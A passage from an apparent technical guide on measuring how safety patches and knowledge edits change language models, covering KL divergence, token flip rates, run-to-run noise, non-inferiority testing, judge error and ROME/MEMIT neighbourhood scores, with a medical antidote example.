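KL divergence is also 0 for identical models, but it has no upper limit. It is the average logarithm of the ratio of the old model's probability for a token to the patched model's, weighted by how often the old model would use each token. It becomes infinite if the patched model gives zero probability to a token that the old model might have chosen. Swapping the two models generally changes the value, so a report should state the direction. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

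The table shows both measures for three possible patches to the lawnmower answer.

| Chance of a helpful opening after the patch | Total variation | KL divergence (nats) | Reply under greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.08 | 0.013 | Helps |
| 49% | 0.11 | 0.024 | Refuses |
| 44% | 0.16 | 0.052 | Refuses |

Total variation doubles and KL quadruples from the top row to the bottom row. For small changes in general, total variation grows in proportion to the size of the change, and KL grows in proportion to its square.

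A reply has many tokens, so evaluators usually average the difference between the two models across them. They take a fixed text, often the old model's own reply, give both models the same words up to each position, and compare their probabilities for the next token. This procedure, called teacher forcing, keeps the comparison fair because both models always predict from the same preceding text.

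### How many tokens change for a given distance

It is hard to tell from an average KL of 0.01 how often a model will behave differently. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) measured how the two are related in 802 altered copies of 19 open models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Felicio made the copies in nine ways, including rounding the weights, setting some of them to zero, removing whole layers and adding random noise. The test texts included school mathematics, exam questions and encyclopedia articles.

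For each copy, Felicio calculated the average KL, the average total variation and the flip rate. Felicio defines a flip differently from Dutta and colleagues, as any position where the most probable token changes, whether for better or worse. The flip rate is therefore churn measured on single tokens under greedy decoding.

The flip rate was close to the total variation. The median ratio between them was 1.05, and for 95% of copies the ratio was between 0.89 and 1.29. So if the average total variation is 0.02, about 2% of the model's top tokens have probably changed. The ratio varied with the text, from 1.00 on school mathematics to 1.21 on ordinary prose.

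KL has no such direct reading. A flip occurs when the gap between the two leading tokens closes, and a small disturbance moves that gap in proportion to its size, while KL grows with the square. Flips therefore follow the square root of KL:

$$\text{flip rate} \approx \kappa\sqrt{\text{KL}}$$

The factor *κ* varied about fourfold, from 0.130 to 0.565, across 54 combinations of a model and a text collection. For a given model, changing the text collection changed *κ* by a factor of 1.6 to 2.6.

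Most of this variation arises because averaging KL and then taking the square root gives a different result from taking the square root at each token and then averaging. For example, two texts of 100 tokens could both have an average KL of 0.01. If every token in the first has a KL of 0.01, the square roots average 0.1. If four tokens in the second have a KL of 0.25 and the rest have none, the square roots average only 0.02. Total variation at a single token was typically about half the square root of KL, so the first text would have about five changed tokens and the second about one. School mathematics resembles the second text, because most tokens in a calculation are nearly certain and the disagreement is concentrated in a few. Uncertainty is spread more evenly in ordinary prose.

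This matters when someone compares figures from different reports. Felicio took pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10% and checked whether each measure ranked them correctly. For copies of different models tested on different texts, KL gave the wrong order in 10.8% of pairs and total variation in 1.3%. For copies of one model tested on one text, KL was wrong in only 0.2%, so it works well for choosing between versions of the same patch on the same test.

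Felicio also recorded predictions before testing eight of the models on a new collection of programming problems. The ratio of flips to total variation held for all eight, at 0.98 to 1.05, while three predictions about KL each failed for at least half of them. In a further test on three new models, the ratio stayed within the expected range for 37 of 38 copies compressed with tools used in practice, though it fell to about 0.91 on code for one model.

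The near-equality is an observed regularity and has no general proof. What Felicio does prove is weaker. If the old model's top token leads the runner-up by a margin *δ*, the top token can change only if total variation at that position is at least *δ*/2. In the lawnmower example the margin is 0.20, so a refusal requires a total variation of at least 0.10. Averaged over a text, this gives

$$\text{flip rate} \le F(h) + \frac{2\,\text{TV}}{h}$$

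for any threshold *h*, where *F*(*h*) is the share of positions with a margin below *h*. Suppose 10% of positions have a margin below 0.2 and the average total variation is 0.005. The bound allows up to 15% of tokens to change, although a ratio near one would predict about 0.5%. The compressed copies typically reached only 16% of what the bound allowed. They stayed so far below it because compression disturbs the probabilities much as random noise does, and few of its effects land exactly where the margin is thin.

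### What a limit stated in KL allows

Suppose a developer limits the average KL between the patched model and the old one to 0.01. With the lowest value of *κ* that Felicio found, this limit allows 1.3% of top tokens to change, and with the highest, 5.7%. To hold changes to 2%, the developer would need a KL limit of about 0.024 with the lowest *κ* and 0.00125 with the highest. A limit copied from another company's report, or from a test on another kind of text, could be wrong by a factor of nearly 20.

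The square root also means that halving a KL limit reduces the permitted flips by only about 29%. Felicio observed this effect in models that Google had trained to withstand compression. Compared with ordinary compressed models, they had 29% to 57% of the KL but still had 55% to 77% of the flip rate.

A developer who prefers KL can convert it to a count of changed tokens by running both models on the texts named in the budget. It is then simpler to set the limit on the count itself, as Felicio recommends whenever both models are available. Total variation is more useful for interpreting a figure that others have published.

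Even an accurate count of changed tokens doesn't show whether the answers are worse. Felicio compared two ways of removing weights from Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, at the same KL divergence and nearly the same flip rate on school mathematics. Accuracy fell by 33.3 points with one method and rose by 4.8 with the other.

Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, separate the number of changes from their direction. If *n* of *N* answers switch between right and wrong, and a fraction *f* of those switches are improvements, then

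$$\text{new score} = \text{old score} + \frac{n\,(2f - 1)}{N}$$

With 100 switches in 1,000 questions, the score rises by two points if 60 are improvements and falls by two if only 40 are. Nikolić and colleagues tested 28 compressed versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, another Alibaba model. Across all 28, a higher KL went with a lower score (a rank correlation of −0.72, where −1 is a perfect inverse ordering). Among the 17 closest to the original, KL still rose closely with the number of switches, but its correlation with the score was zero, though with so few models the true correlation could be somewhat different. A high KL is therefore a good reason to suspect damage, but among patches that all stay close to the old model, the one with the lowest KL is not necessarily the best.

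All of this evidence comes from compression, which, unlike a safety patch, is not aimed at any particular behaviour. Felicio did not test fine-tuning in general and warns that the ratio must be checked there, not assumed. A patch that teaches refusal pushes many replies in the same direction, so there is no reason to expect its gains and losses to cancel. Its effect may also fall mostly on the few tokens that determine whether the model helps.

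In an extreme case, an average over tokens could be badly misleading. Suppose the old model opens its replies to harmless questions about tools with a helpful token 99% of the time, and a patch reduces this to 1%. Suppose also that each reply is 200 tokens long and the patch changes nothing after the first token. The KL is about 4.5 nats at the first token and zero at the other 199, so it averages 0.023, about a fifth of the median that Felicio reports for simple 4-bit rounding. Total variation averages only 0.005. Yet the patched model now refuses 99% of these questions. Teacher forcing hides the refusals by feeding the patched model the old model's helpful opening and measuring how it continues. A developer would find them by letting the patched model write its own replies and counting the refusals.

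## Telling a real change from noise

Some of the difference between an old model and a patched one would appear even if the patch had no effect, because a model given the same prompts twice rarely gives all the same answers. The amount of change between two such runs is the noise floor, and a developer needs to know it before attributing a change to the patch.

### Where the noise comes from

Sampling is one source of noise. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four open models, five times at each of several temperatures. Temperature sets how random the sampling is, and zero means greedy decoding. An automated judge labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. At a temperature of 1.0, between 12.6% and 23.6% of requests received more than one label over the five runs, depending on the model. At zero, the range was still 4.9% to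 12.0%, partly because the judge was inconsistent.

Even with greedy decoding, a model can give different replies to the same prompt. Computers round numbers after each addition, so the order of additions affects the last digits. Servers process many requests together, and the size of the batch can change that order. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran a small Qwen model on the same texts alone and in batches of 32. The most probable token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions, all of them near-ties. Running the texts alone a second time changed nothing, so the batch was the cause. One changed token can redirect the rest of a reply, and 53.8% of replies to school mathematics problems differed at some point between the two settings.

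Much of that is harmless variation in wording, but some of it affects correctness. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran the same command twice on Llama-3.1-8B, using 25,282 questions and greedy decoding. Accuracy changed by only 0.02 points, but 1.31% of answers switched between right and wrong. When they changed the serving software or the number or type of processors, between 2.4% and 2.8% of answers switched. A developer should therefore test the original and patched models on the same software and hardware, so that differences in setup don't affect the comparison.

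Training also adds noise, which is why Yan and colleagues' two copies of one network gave different answers. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, trained image classifiers repeatedly on the same data. Two runs disagreed on 5.7% of test pictures in CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, and on 15.2% in the much harder ImageNet. With a smaller network, fixing the starting weights and the order of the data removed all disagreement on an ordinary processor but left 3.7% on a graphics processor. If language models behave similarly, retraining a fine-tuned patch with the same recipe could break different answers. Test results apply only to the weights tested, so a retrained patch needs a new test.

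### Measuring the noise floor

The basic method is to run the old model twice on the test prompts, with the settings users get, and count how often the two runs disagree. The developer then compares the old model with the patched one in the same way.

Subtracting the first figure from the second can hide a real change. Suppose the old model refuses a certain harmless prompt half the time and the patched model always refuses it. Two runs of the old model disagree 50% of the time, and so do a run of the old model and a run of the patched one. The subtraction gives zero. Running the patched model twice as well solves the problem. If the old model refuses with probability *p* and the patched model with probability *q*, and the runs are independent, then

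$$\underbrace{p(1-q)+q(1-p)}_{\text{old against patched}}-\underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}\big[2p(1-p)+2q(1-q)\big]}_{\text{average of each against itself}}=(p-q)^2$$

In this example the patched model always gives the same answer, so the two models' average rate of self-disagreement is 25%. The excess is also 25%, which is the square of the real shift of 0.5.

Noise floors differ too much between models for a developer to use one model's figure for another. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) reports two runs of several models on 294 queries each. Between runs, Gemini 3.7 Flash had no flips and DeepSeek V4 Flash had 32, or 10.9%. Two runs give only a rough estimate, and *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes using three runs for each baseline.

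Even if a model always gave the same reply to the same prompt, a different set of prompts would give a different result. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this variation data noise, and calls the variation between runs on the same prompts prediction noise. Rerunning the same prompts reveals only prediction noise, which can be reduced by averaging several replies to each prompt. Comparing two models prompt by prompt reduces data noise, because both models get the same easy and hard prompts. Wang estimates that using both methods on the 164 problems in HumanEval lowers the smallest difference one can reliably detect between typical models from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

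### Which individual answers have really changed

Repeated sampling can also help identify the questions on which a model has changed. Researchers in clinical psychology use the reliable change index to decide whether a patient's score has moved by more than measurement error. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) applies this method to models, with each exam question in place of a patient.

Cacioli compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3, all at 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each model answered 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro ten times at a temperature of 0.7. The questions were divided equally among physics, law, psychology and economics. A question's score is the share of the ten answers that were correct, and its index is

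$$\text{RCI}=\frac{p_{\text{new}}-p_{\text{old}}}{S_{\text{diff}}},\qquad S_{\text{diff}}=\sqrt{\text{SEM}_{\text{old}}^2+\text{SEM}_{\text{new}}^2},\qquad \text{SEM}=\text{SD}(p)\sqrt{1-r}$$

SD(*p*) is the standard deviation of a model's scores across questions. The reliability *r* reflects how well the scores from five of the ten answers to each question match those from the other five. An index above 1.96 counts as a reliable improvement and one below −1.96 as a reliable deterioration. For the Llama pair, *S*_diff was 0.085, so a question whose correct answers fell from nine in ten to five in ten had an index of −4.7.

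| | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy | +1.6 points | +2.8 points |
| Questions reliably improved | 11.0% | 15.3% |
| Questions reliably worse | 10.3% | 12.7% |
| Total reliably changed | 21.3% | 28.0% |
| Median shift among these | 5 answers in 10 | 9 answers in 10 |

Most of the remaining questions could show little change, because both versions always got them right or always got them wrong. The overall rise in accuracy concealed that losses outnumbered gains in physics for Llama and in law for Qwen.

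Cacioli also checked the Llama results against single greedy runs. The greedy runs flagged 329 questions as changed, but the index classed 83 of these (25%) as unchanged. They also missed 179 (42%) of the 425 questions that the index classed as changed. A developer who runs each prompt once may therefore overlook many shifts in probability.

These error rates assume that the index is right, which there is reason to doubt for small shifts. It uses one value of *S*_diff for every question, although chance affects scores most when a model is right about half the time. For the Llama pair, a shift of two answers in ten is enough to count as reliable. But if the same model answers a question it gets right half the time in two sets of ten, the two scores will differ by at least two answers about half the time. Cacioli considers the single value conservative, because a version that varied it by difficulty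 flagged even more changes. Chance is very unlikely to explain the median Qwen shift of nine answers in ten, but it may well explain some of the smaller shifts.

A permutation test, which shuffled the version labels 1,000 times, gave mixed results. A count passed if it exceeded the 95th percentile of the shuffled counts. For Qwen that threshold was 299, so the 306 improvements passed narrowly and the 254 deteriorations failed. For Llama it was 229, and both the 321 improvements and the 270 deteriorations passed. But the Llama counts add up to 591 questions, while the percentages in the table imply 426 of 2,000 (21.3%), made up of 220 improvements and 206 deteriorations, neither of which would pass. Drawing ten more answers from each old model would have been a more direct check, because it would have shown how many questions the index flagged when nothing had changed.

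Dutta and colleagues also found that gains and losses largely cancel in compressed models. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) gathered 1,707 published comparisons between such models and their originals, and the median churn was about five times the median change in accuracy.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose a developer tests a patch on 200 harmless prompts. The patched model refuses three that the old model answered and answers one that it refused. If the patch had no overall effect, each of these four changes would be equally likely to go either way, and three or more of them would be new refusals 31% of the time. The difference is not statistically significant, but with so few prompts, the true rise in refusals could easily be more than two percentage points.

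If a rule releases every patch unless tests find statistically significant harm, a harmful patch is more likely to pass when the testing is weak. In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) simulated an update that lowered the score in one category by 2.2 points, more than the 2 points allowed. With 512 examples, this rule released the update in 92.7% of trials.

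A non-inferiority test starts from the opposite assumption, that the patched model is unacceptably worse, unless the data rule this out. The developer first sets a margin, the largest acceptable loss. The patch passes only if the upper confidence bound on the loss is below this margin. In the same simulation, the harmful update passed this test in 2.9% of trials.

The following invented case uses 2,000 harmless prompts. The patched model newly refuses *b* = 30 of them and newly answers *c* = 14, so the net rise in refusals is 16 prompts, or 0.8 points. Kübler and colleagues give the variance of such a difference when both models face the same *N* prompts. Its square root is the standard error:

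$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{b+c}{N}-\left(\frac{b-c}{N}\right)^2\right]}\approx 0.33\text{ points}$$

The one-sided 95% upper bound is 0.8 + 1.645 × 0.33, or about 1.35 points, so the patch passes a margin of 1.5 points but fails a margin of 1. Its effect is also statistically significant, because a split of 30 to 14 or worse would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. So a patch can cause a real increase in refusals and still be acceptable. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) recommends allowing a 2.5% chance of wrongly passing a patch instead of 5%. This raises the bound to about 1.45 points, which is still within the wider margin.

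Keeping the results paired by prompt changes the conclusion. If the developer had recorded only the totals, 60 refusals before the patch and 76 after it, treating them as two unrelated samples would give a standard error of 0.57 points and an upper bound of 1.74. The patch would then fail both margins, and its effect would no longer be statistically significant.

Run-to-run noise also raises the bound. If it flips another 20 prompts in each direction, the net rise stays at 0.8 points, but the standard error grows to 0.46 and the bound to 1.55, so the patch now fails the 1.5-point margin as well. Averaging several replies to each prompt would lower the bound.

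Failing a margin of 1 point does not prove that the true rise exceeds it. The developer can collect more prompts, and Singh gives a formula for planning how many. For an 80% chance of passing,

$$n\approx\left(\frac{(1.645+0.842)\sqrt{p_d}}{m}\right)^2$$

where *p_d* is the share of prompts on which the models disagree and *m* is the margin. With 2.2% disagreement and a margin of 1 point, the developer needs about 1,360 prompts. Halving the margin multiplies this by four. The formula assumes that the patch causes no net change, and otherwise the distance between the true change and the margin replaces *m*. If refusals have really risen by 0.8 points, only 0.2 points remain, and the developer needs about 34,000 prompts.

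Singh also examined 16 public claims that a compressed model matched its original. None stated a numerical margin in advance.

### Events too rare to appear in the test

When the patched model makes no mistakes in a test, the standard error doesn't show how uncertain the failure rate is, because the formula gives zero. If a failure has probability *r* on each of *n* independent prompts, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *r*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*. So after no failures on *n* prompts, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three.

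After Arif and colleagues' refusal patch, for instance, each model gave no unsafe answers to 320 harmful requests, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.9%. To show with 95% confidence that failures occur less than once in 10,000 requests, a developer would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. The prompts must also resemble what users send, because even 30,000 paraphrases of one question would be weak evidence of how the model answers other questions.

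### Testing many categories at once

An average can hide harm in one category, so a developer may want to test categories such as medicine, law and chemistry separately. If a harmless patch undergoes 20 independent tests for harm, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. This reduces false alarms but makes real harm harder to detect. In the simulation by Zhang and colleagues, with 32 categories and a Bonferroni correction, the rule that releases a patch unless a test finds significant harm let the harmful update through in 99.7% of trials.

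Non-inferiority tests avoid this problem if the patch has to pass in every category. A patch that does too much damage in one category has at most a 5% chance of passing that category's test, however many other tests there are, so no correction for the number of tests is necessary. The simulated release rate with 32 categories was 2.6%.

A harmless patch is more likely to fail when it has to pass more tests. A patch with a 95% chance of passing each of 32 independent tests has only a 19% chance of passing them all. Zhang and colleagues had this problem with small classifiers of handwritten digits. They had 35 to 37 test images for each digit and allowed a loss of 3 points. Every proposed update failed, including some about as accurate as the old model. A developer with little data may do better to test a few broad categories than many with only a handful of prompts each.

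Testing many versions of a patch makes it more likely that a harmful one will pass by luck. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates, all slightly over the limit, and released any that passed an uncorrected test. At least one harmful candidate passed in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the test's 5% error rate by 100 reduced this to 3.0%. A developer can also choose the best version on one set of prompts and test it once on another. If it fails, a revised patch needs fresh prompts, because repeated attempts on the same ones would eventually produce a pass by luck.

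### When the judge makes mistakes

Few developers can afford to pay people to read every reply, so they often use another language model to label the replies. Larsen found that two such judges agreed on 89.1% of replies. Many of the disagreements were over whether a reply was a refusal or a partial answer. One judge also labelled identical replies differently: Qwen 2.5 had given exactly the same reply five times to each of 154 requests, and the judge gave mixed labels to nine of these sets.

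Systematic errors are harder to average out. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe them with two rates. Applied to refusals, sensitivity *q*₁ is the share of real refusals that the judge labels as refusals, and specificity *q*₀ is the share of real answers that it labels as answers. If the true refusal rate is *θ*, the measured rate is

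$$\theta q_1+(1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

Suppose 2% of replies are refusals, and the judge that labels them has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%. The measured refusal rate is 4.7%, more than double the true rate, because the judge mislabels 3% of the ordinary answers as refusals. If the judge's two error rates are the same for both models, the measured difference between the models is much less distorted, and a true rise of 0.8 percentage points appears as 0.7.

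However, a patch can change the judge's error rates. A patched model might add warnings to its answers, and the judge might mistake some of those answers for refusals. If the judge's specificity falls from 97% to 96%, measured refusals rise by about one point even though the true rate has not changed. That would be enough for the patch to fail the 1-point margin in the worked case.

Lee and colleagues recommend having people label a sample of replies, estimating the judge's two rates from those labels and solving the equation for *θ*. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that rates estimated on one model can mislead when applied to another. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 when judging Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 when judging Gemma 3, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. A corrected comparison in that subject that used the same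 rates for both models confidently favoured the wrong one. The human-labelled sample should therefore include replies from both the old and the patched model.

People should also read the replies whose labels changed. The worked case has only 44 such pairs, and reading them would show how many are real refusals, answers with a new warning, or mistakes by the judge. They should read a random sample of the other 1,956 pairs too, since the judge may have missed refusals there.

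## Knowledge edits and the facts around them

Suppose a model tells users that naloxone is the antidote for a paracetamol overdose. Naloxone reverses the effects of opioids such as morphine. Doctors treat paracetamol poisoning with acetylcysteine, and delaying treatment can cause liver failure. A developer could correct the model with a knowledge edit that replaces one object (naloxone) with another (acetylcysteine) for a given subject (paracetamol overdose) and relation (antidote). The edited model should still recommend naloxone for a morphine overdose.

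### How ROME and MEMIT write a fact

Each layer of a language model has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token on its own. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the parts of the model that matter most in recalling a fact. They scrambled the subject in 1,000 factual prompts, so that the model tended to lose the answer, then restored its activations piece by piece to see which ones brought the answer back. Restoring the feed-forward activations in the middle layers had a strong effect at the last token of the subject's name.

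Their editing method, ROME, treats a weight matrix *W* in one of these blocks as a memory. A vector *k*, the key, represents the subject, and *Wk*, the value, represents what the model recalls about it. ROME first computes the subject's key, *k*\*, as an average over short random texts that end with the subject. It then searches for a value, *v*\*, that makes the model predict the new object. A penalty applies if the model's predictions after "paracetamol overdose is a" move away from the old ones, so that the edit doesn't change what kind of thing the subject is. The new matrix *Ŵ* solves

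$$\min_{\hat W}\ \|\hat W K - V\| \quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat W k_* = v_*$$

where *K* and *V* hold the keys and values that the block already stores. Nobody has a list of these, so ROME estimates the statistics it needs from Wikipedia text.

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the approach to thousands of facts at once with a method called MEMIT. ROME requires the new fact to hold exactly, whereas MEMIT, as *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) points out, relaxes that requirement. In each of several layers, MEMIT looks for the change *Δ* that minimises

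$$\underbrace{\sum_{i}\|(W+\Delta)k_i-m_i\|^2}_{\text{error on the new facts}}+\ \lambda\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_k\|\Delta k\|^2}_{\text{change to everything else}}$$

where *k_i* and *m_i* are the key and the desired value for each new fact, and the average in the second term runs over keys from ordinary text. The weight *λ* sets how much preservation counts. For a single edit, the exact solution moves the subject's value only part of the way to the desired one:

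$$\text{fraction of the way}=\frac{q}{q+\lambda}$$

Here *q* measures how unusual the subject's key is. Its average over ordinary text equals the number of entries in a key, which is 16,384 for GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. With the usual *λ* of 15,000, a key with this average *q* moves about 52% of the way in one layer. It moves 1% if *λ* is a hundred times larger and 99% if *λ* is a hundred times smaller.

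The edit also affects other facts, by an amount that depends on how much their keys overlap with the edited fact's key. For a single edit, *λ* scales the intended change and these side effects by the same factor, so raising *λ* weakens the edit without making it more selective, at least within one layer. With many edits at once, *λ* also affects the direction of the change.

The right *λ* differs between models. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) uses 15,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for a LLaMA model. A developer can't use *λ* as a change budget, because it doesn't set an explicit limit on how many answers change.

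### Three scores for neighbouring facts

Researchers usually test an edit's specificity with prompts about other subjects that share the old object. For the paracetamol edit, one such prompt is "The antidote for a morphine overdose is". The neighbourhood score is the share of these prompts on which the edited model gives a higher probability to the correct object than to the edit's new object. The neighbourhood magnitude is the average difference between the two probabilities. Neighbourhood KL divergence compares the original and edited models' probabilities for every possible next token.

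In this invented case, the edit does serious damage:

| Next token after the morphine prompt | Old model | Edited model |
|---|---|---|
| Naloxone | 60% | 20% |
| Acetylcysteine | 1% | 15% |
| Charcoal | 5% | 31% |
| Anything else | 34% | 34% |

The edited model would recommend charcoal. The neighbourhood score still counts the fact as preserved, because naloxone is still more probable than acetylcysteine. The magnitude falls from 0.59 to 0.05, and the KL divergence is 0.54 nats, so either measure would reveal the damage. A report should define "magnitude", since some researchers use the term for the correct object's probability alone.

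### When the prompt mentions the edited subject

*Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) introduced the KL score and a harder set of prompts. The work started from CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements to write into models. Because the statements are false, an edit's effects are easy to recognise. In one example, a model was edited to place the Louvre in Rome. When a prompt mentioned the Louvre first, the edited model also completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome".

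The new benchmark, CounterFact+, therefore puts the edited statement in front of each neighbourhood prompt. The table gives neighbourhood scores for GPT-J after single edits.

| | Ordinary prompts | Edited statement placed first |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 83% | 63% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 79% | 54% |
| ROME | 79% | 33% |
| MEMIT | 82% | 40% |

ROME fell from 79% to 33%, but the unedited model also lost 20 points, so the edit did not cause the whole drop. A fairer estimate of ROME's side effects is its gap from the unedited model on the same prompts, which grew from 4 points to 30. MEMIT's gap grew from 1 point to 23. Constrained fine-tuning went from joint last of the three methods to first.

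The KL scores rose about fivefold for ROME and elevenfold for MEMIT, but a developer should not copy the absolute figures into a budget. ROME's average on the harder prompts was 0.000018, while the shift in its neighbourhood magnitude implies at least 0.026 nats. The software may have averaged the KL terms over the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary instead of adding them up.

Users often mention an edited subject alongside others. For example, someone who has taken co-codamol, which combines paracetamol with the opioid codeine, may well ask about both drugs in one message. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, confirmed that such prompts remain a problem in newer models. They also tested unrelated facts about the edited subject, and found that a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in New York might give "New York" as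 the tower's colour. After single edits to Llama 3 8B with ROME, the score on other facts about the same subject fell from 92.7% to 29.4%, while the ordinary neighbourhood score fell only from 87.2% to 82.2%.

Wang and colleagues traced much of the damage to attention. After an edit, some attention blocks focus too heavily on the edited subject and carry the new object into answers where it doesn't belong. When they restored the pre-edit attention weights in ten consecutive layers of GPT-J, the probability of the wrong object fell by 54% in one test and 90% in another. They then changed the editing objective to penalise excess attention. This raised Llama 3's score on other facts about the subject from 29.4% to 47.7%, about half of what it was before the edit. Success on paraphrases of the edited fact fell from 99.5% to 96.9%.

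### Comparing the edited model with its former self

A test of whether an edit preserves knowledge also has to establish what the model knew beforehand. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, put 2,000 specificity questions from ZsRE, a widely used set of factual questions, to an unedited Llama 3 8B. A second model judged that only about 33% of the replies agreed with the listed answers. For the other two thirds, these questions test whether an edit has preserved knowledge that the model did not have.

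They also criticise the strictest score for depending on exact wording. It requires the model's top choice to match the listed answer at every token, so "MIT" fails if the list has the full name. Even on the questions where Llama 3 agreed with the list, its strict score was 0.5% before any edit, so no edit could lower it by much.

A more lenient score gives the model the earlier tokens of the listed answer and counts how often it predicts the next one. But some answers are partly predictable without the question, since "Institute of Technology" is likely to follow "Massachusetts" in almost any context. Llama 3 scored 40.6% where its answer matched the list and 37.6% where it did not, so this score depends very little on whether the model has learned the fact.

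Liu and colleagues propose dropping the listed answers and comparing the edited model with the old one at the point where the reply begins. They use KL divergence and the overlap between the two models' *k* most probable tokens:

$$\text{top-}k\text{ overlap}=\frac{|S_k(\text{old})\cap S_k(\text{edited})|}{k}$$

With *k* = 1, this measure is the share of prompts on which the top token stays the same, or one minus churn for the first token. The comparison of the measures used 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, made in one batch with MEMIT at different values of *λ*. In this table, the usual score is a version of the neighbourhood score for CounterFact and the lenient token score for ZsRE.

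| *λ* | CounterFact, usual score | CounterFact, same top token | ZsRE, usual score | ZsRE, same top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 89.3% | 100% | 38.5% | 100% |
| 1,500,000 | 89.7% | 95.4% | 39.4% | 82.6% |
| 15,000 | 87.7% | 76.8% | 43.4% | 43.6% |
| 150 | 87.1% | 74.1% | 42.9% | 29.4% |

With the usual *λ* of 15,000, the edits appear to have improved the model's unrelated knowledge when measured by the ZsRE token score, although its top token changed on more than half of the questions.

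Some of that change may be harmless. The strict ZsRE score rose from 0.2% to 5.2%, so the edited model was more likely to begin with the listed answer. A model that used to open with "The actor was" and now opens with the actor's name has changed its first token but not its answer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a measure taken at one position misses much of a reply. They also judge the measures partly by how closely each one tracks the strength of the preservation term. A measure of all change will do well on that test even if the change is harmless.

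Their comparison of ten editing methods is more persuasive. The methods' rankings on CounterFact and ZsRE correlated at 0.97 when judged by the top token, 0.28 by strict match, and −0.09 by the usual scores in the table. The measure also affected which method looked better. On ZsRE, AlphaEdit beat MEMIT on the token score, 45.3% to 43.3%, but kept the same top token on 32.6% of questions, compared with 46.0% for MEMIT.

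An edit that barely takes effect can look very specific. On CounterFact, a method called WISE left the top token unchanged on 97.7% of prompts, but only 18.0% of its edits succeeded, compared with 97.4% of MEMIT's. Any report of specificity should therefore include the edit's success rate.

Other researchers have begun to use this kind of comparison. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* reports KL divergence and top-*k* overlap alongside the usual specificity score. In *KLOD*, Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026) use a comparison with the old model during the editing itself. Their method stops strengthening an edit once the new object's tokens reach a set probability (85% in the main tests) and penalises changes in the relative probabilities of all other tokens. After 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, it preserved 44.8% of the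 old predictions on unrelated prompts, against 1.9% for a comparable fine-tuning method. But its edits carried over to 47.4% of rephrased prompts, against 55.8% for the fine-tuning method. A developer who sets a tight limit on side effects may therefore need to check that paraphrases of the dangerous question still get the corrected answer.

### The case for checking correct answers

A score based on agreement with the old model counts accidental corrections as damage. This is a particular problem here because a model that confused one antidote may have confused others, and medical facts usually have an authoritative answer to score against instead.

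The two approaches can be combined by testing only questions that the old model answered correctly. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, did this with questions from medical exams. They edited in answers that a model had got wrong, then asked it off-topic questions that it had previously answered correctly. After single edits to Llama 3.1 8B, this is how the methods did on the two exam collections:

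| | Edits that succeeded | Earlier correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.0% and 32.7% | 63.0% and 61.6% |
| MEMIT | 39.1% and 28.3% | 50.0% and 64.8% |
| AlphaEdit | 47.8% and 43.9% | 76.1% and 86.7% |

These losses are much larger than the few points that ROME and MEMIT lose on ordinary neighbourhood prompts. Part of the loss could come from how the questions were chosen. The set contains only questions the model had already answered correctly, some perhaps by luck, so the score could only stay the same or fall on a second run. Rerunning the unedited model would show how much of the loss this explains. Even so, the results suggest that an editing method with a good record on general facts may not be safe for medical ones.

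For the antidote edit, a judge who accepts different wordings should check the replies to questions that have a reliable answer. The other replies can be compared with the old model's.

### Side effects of repairing code models

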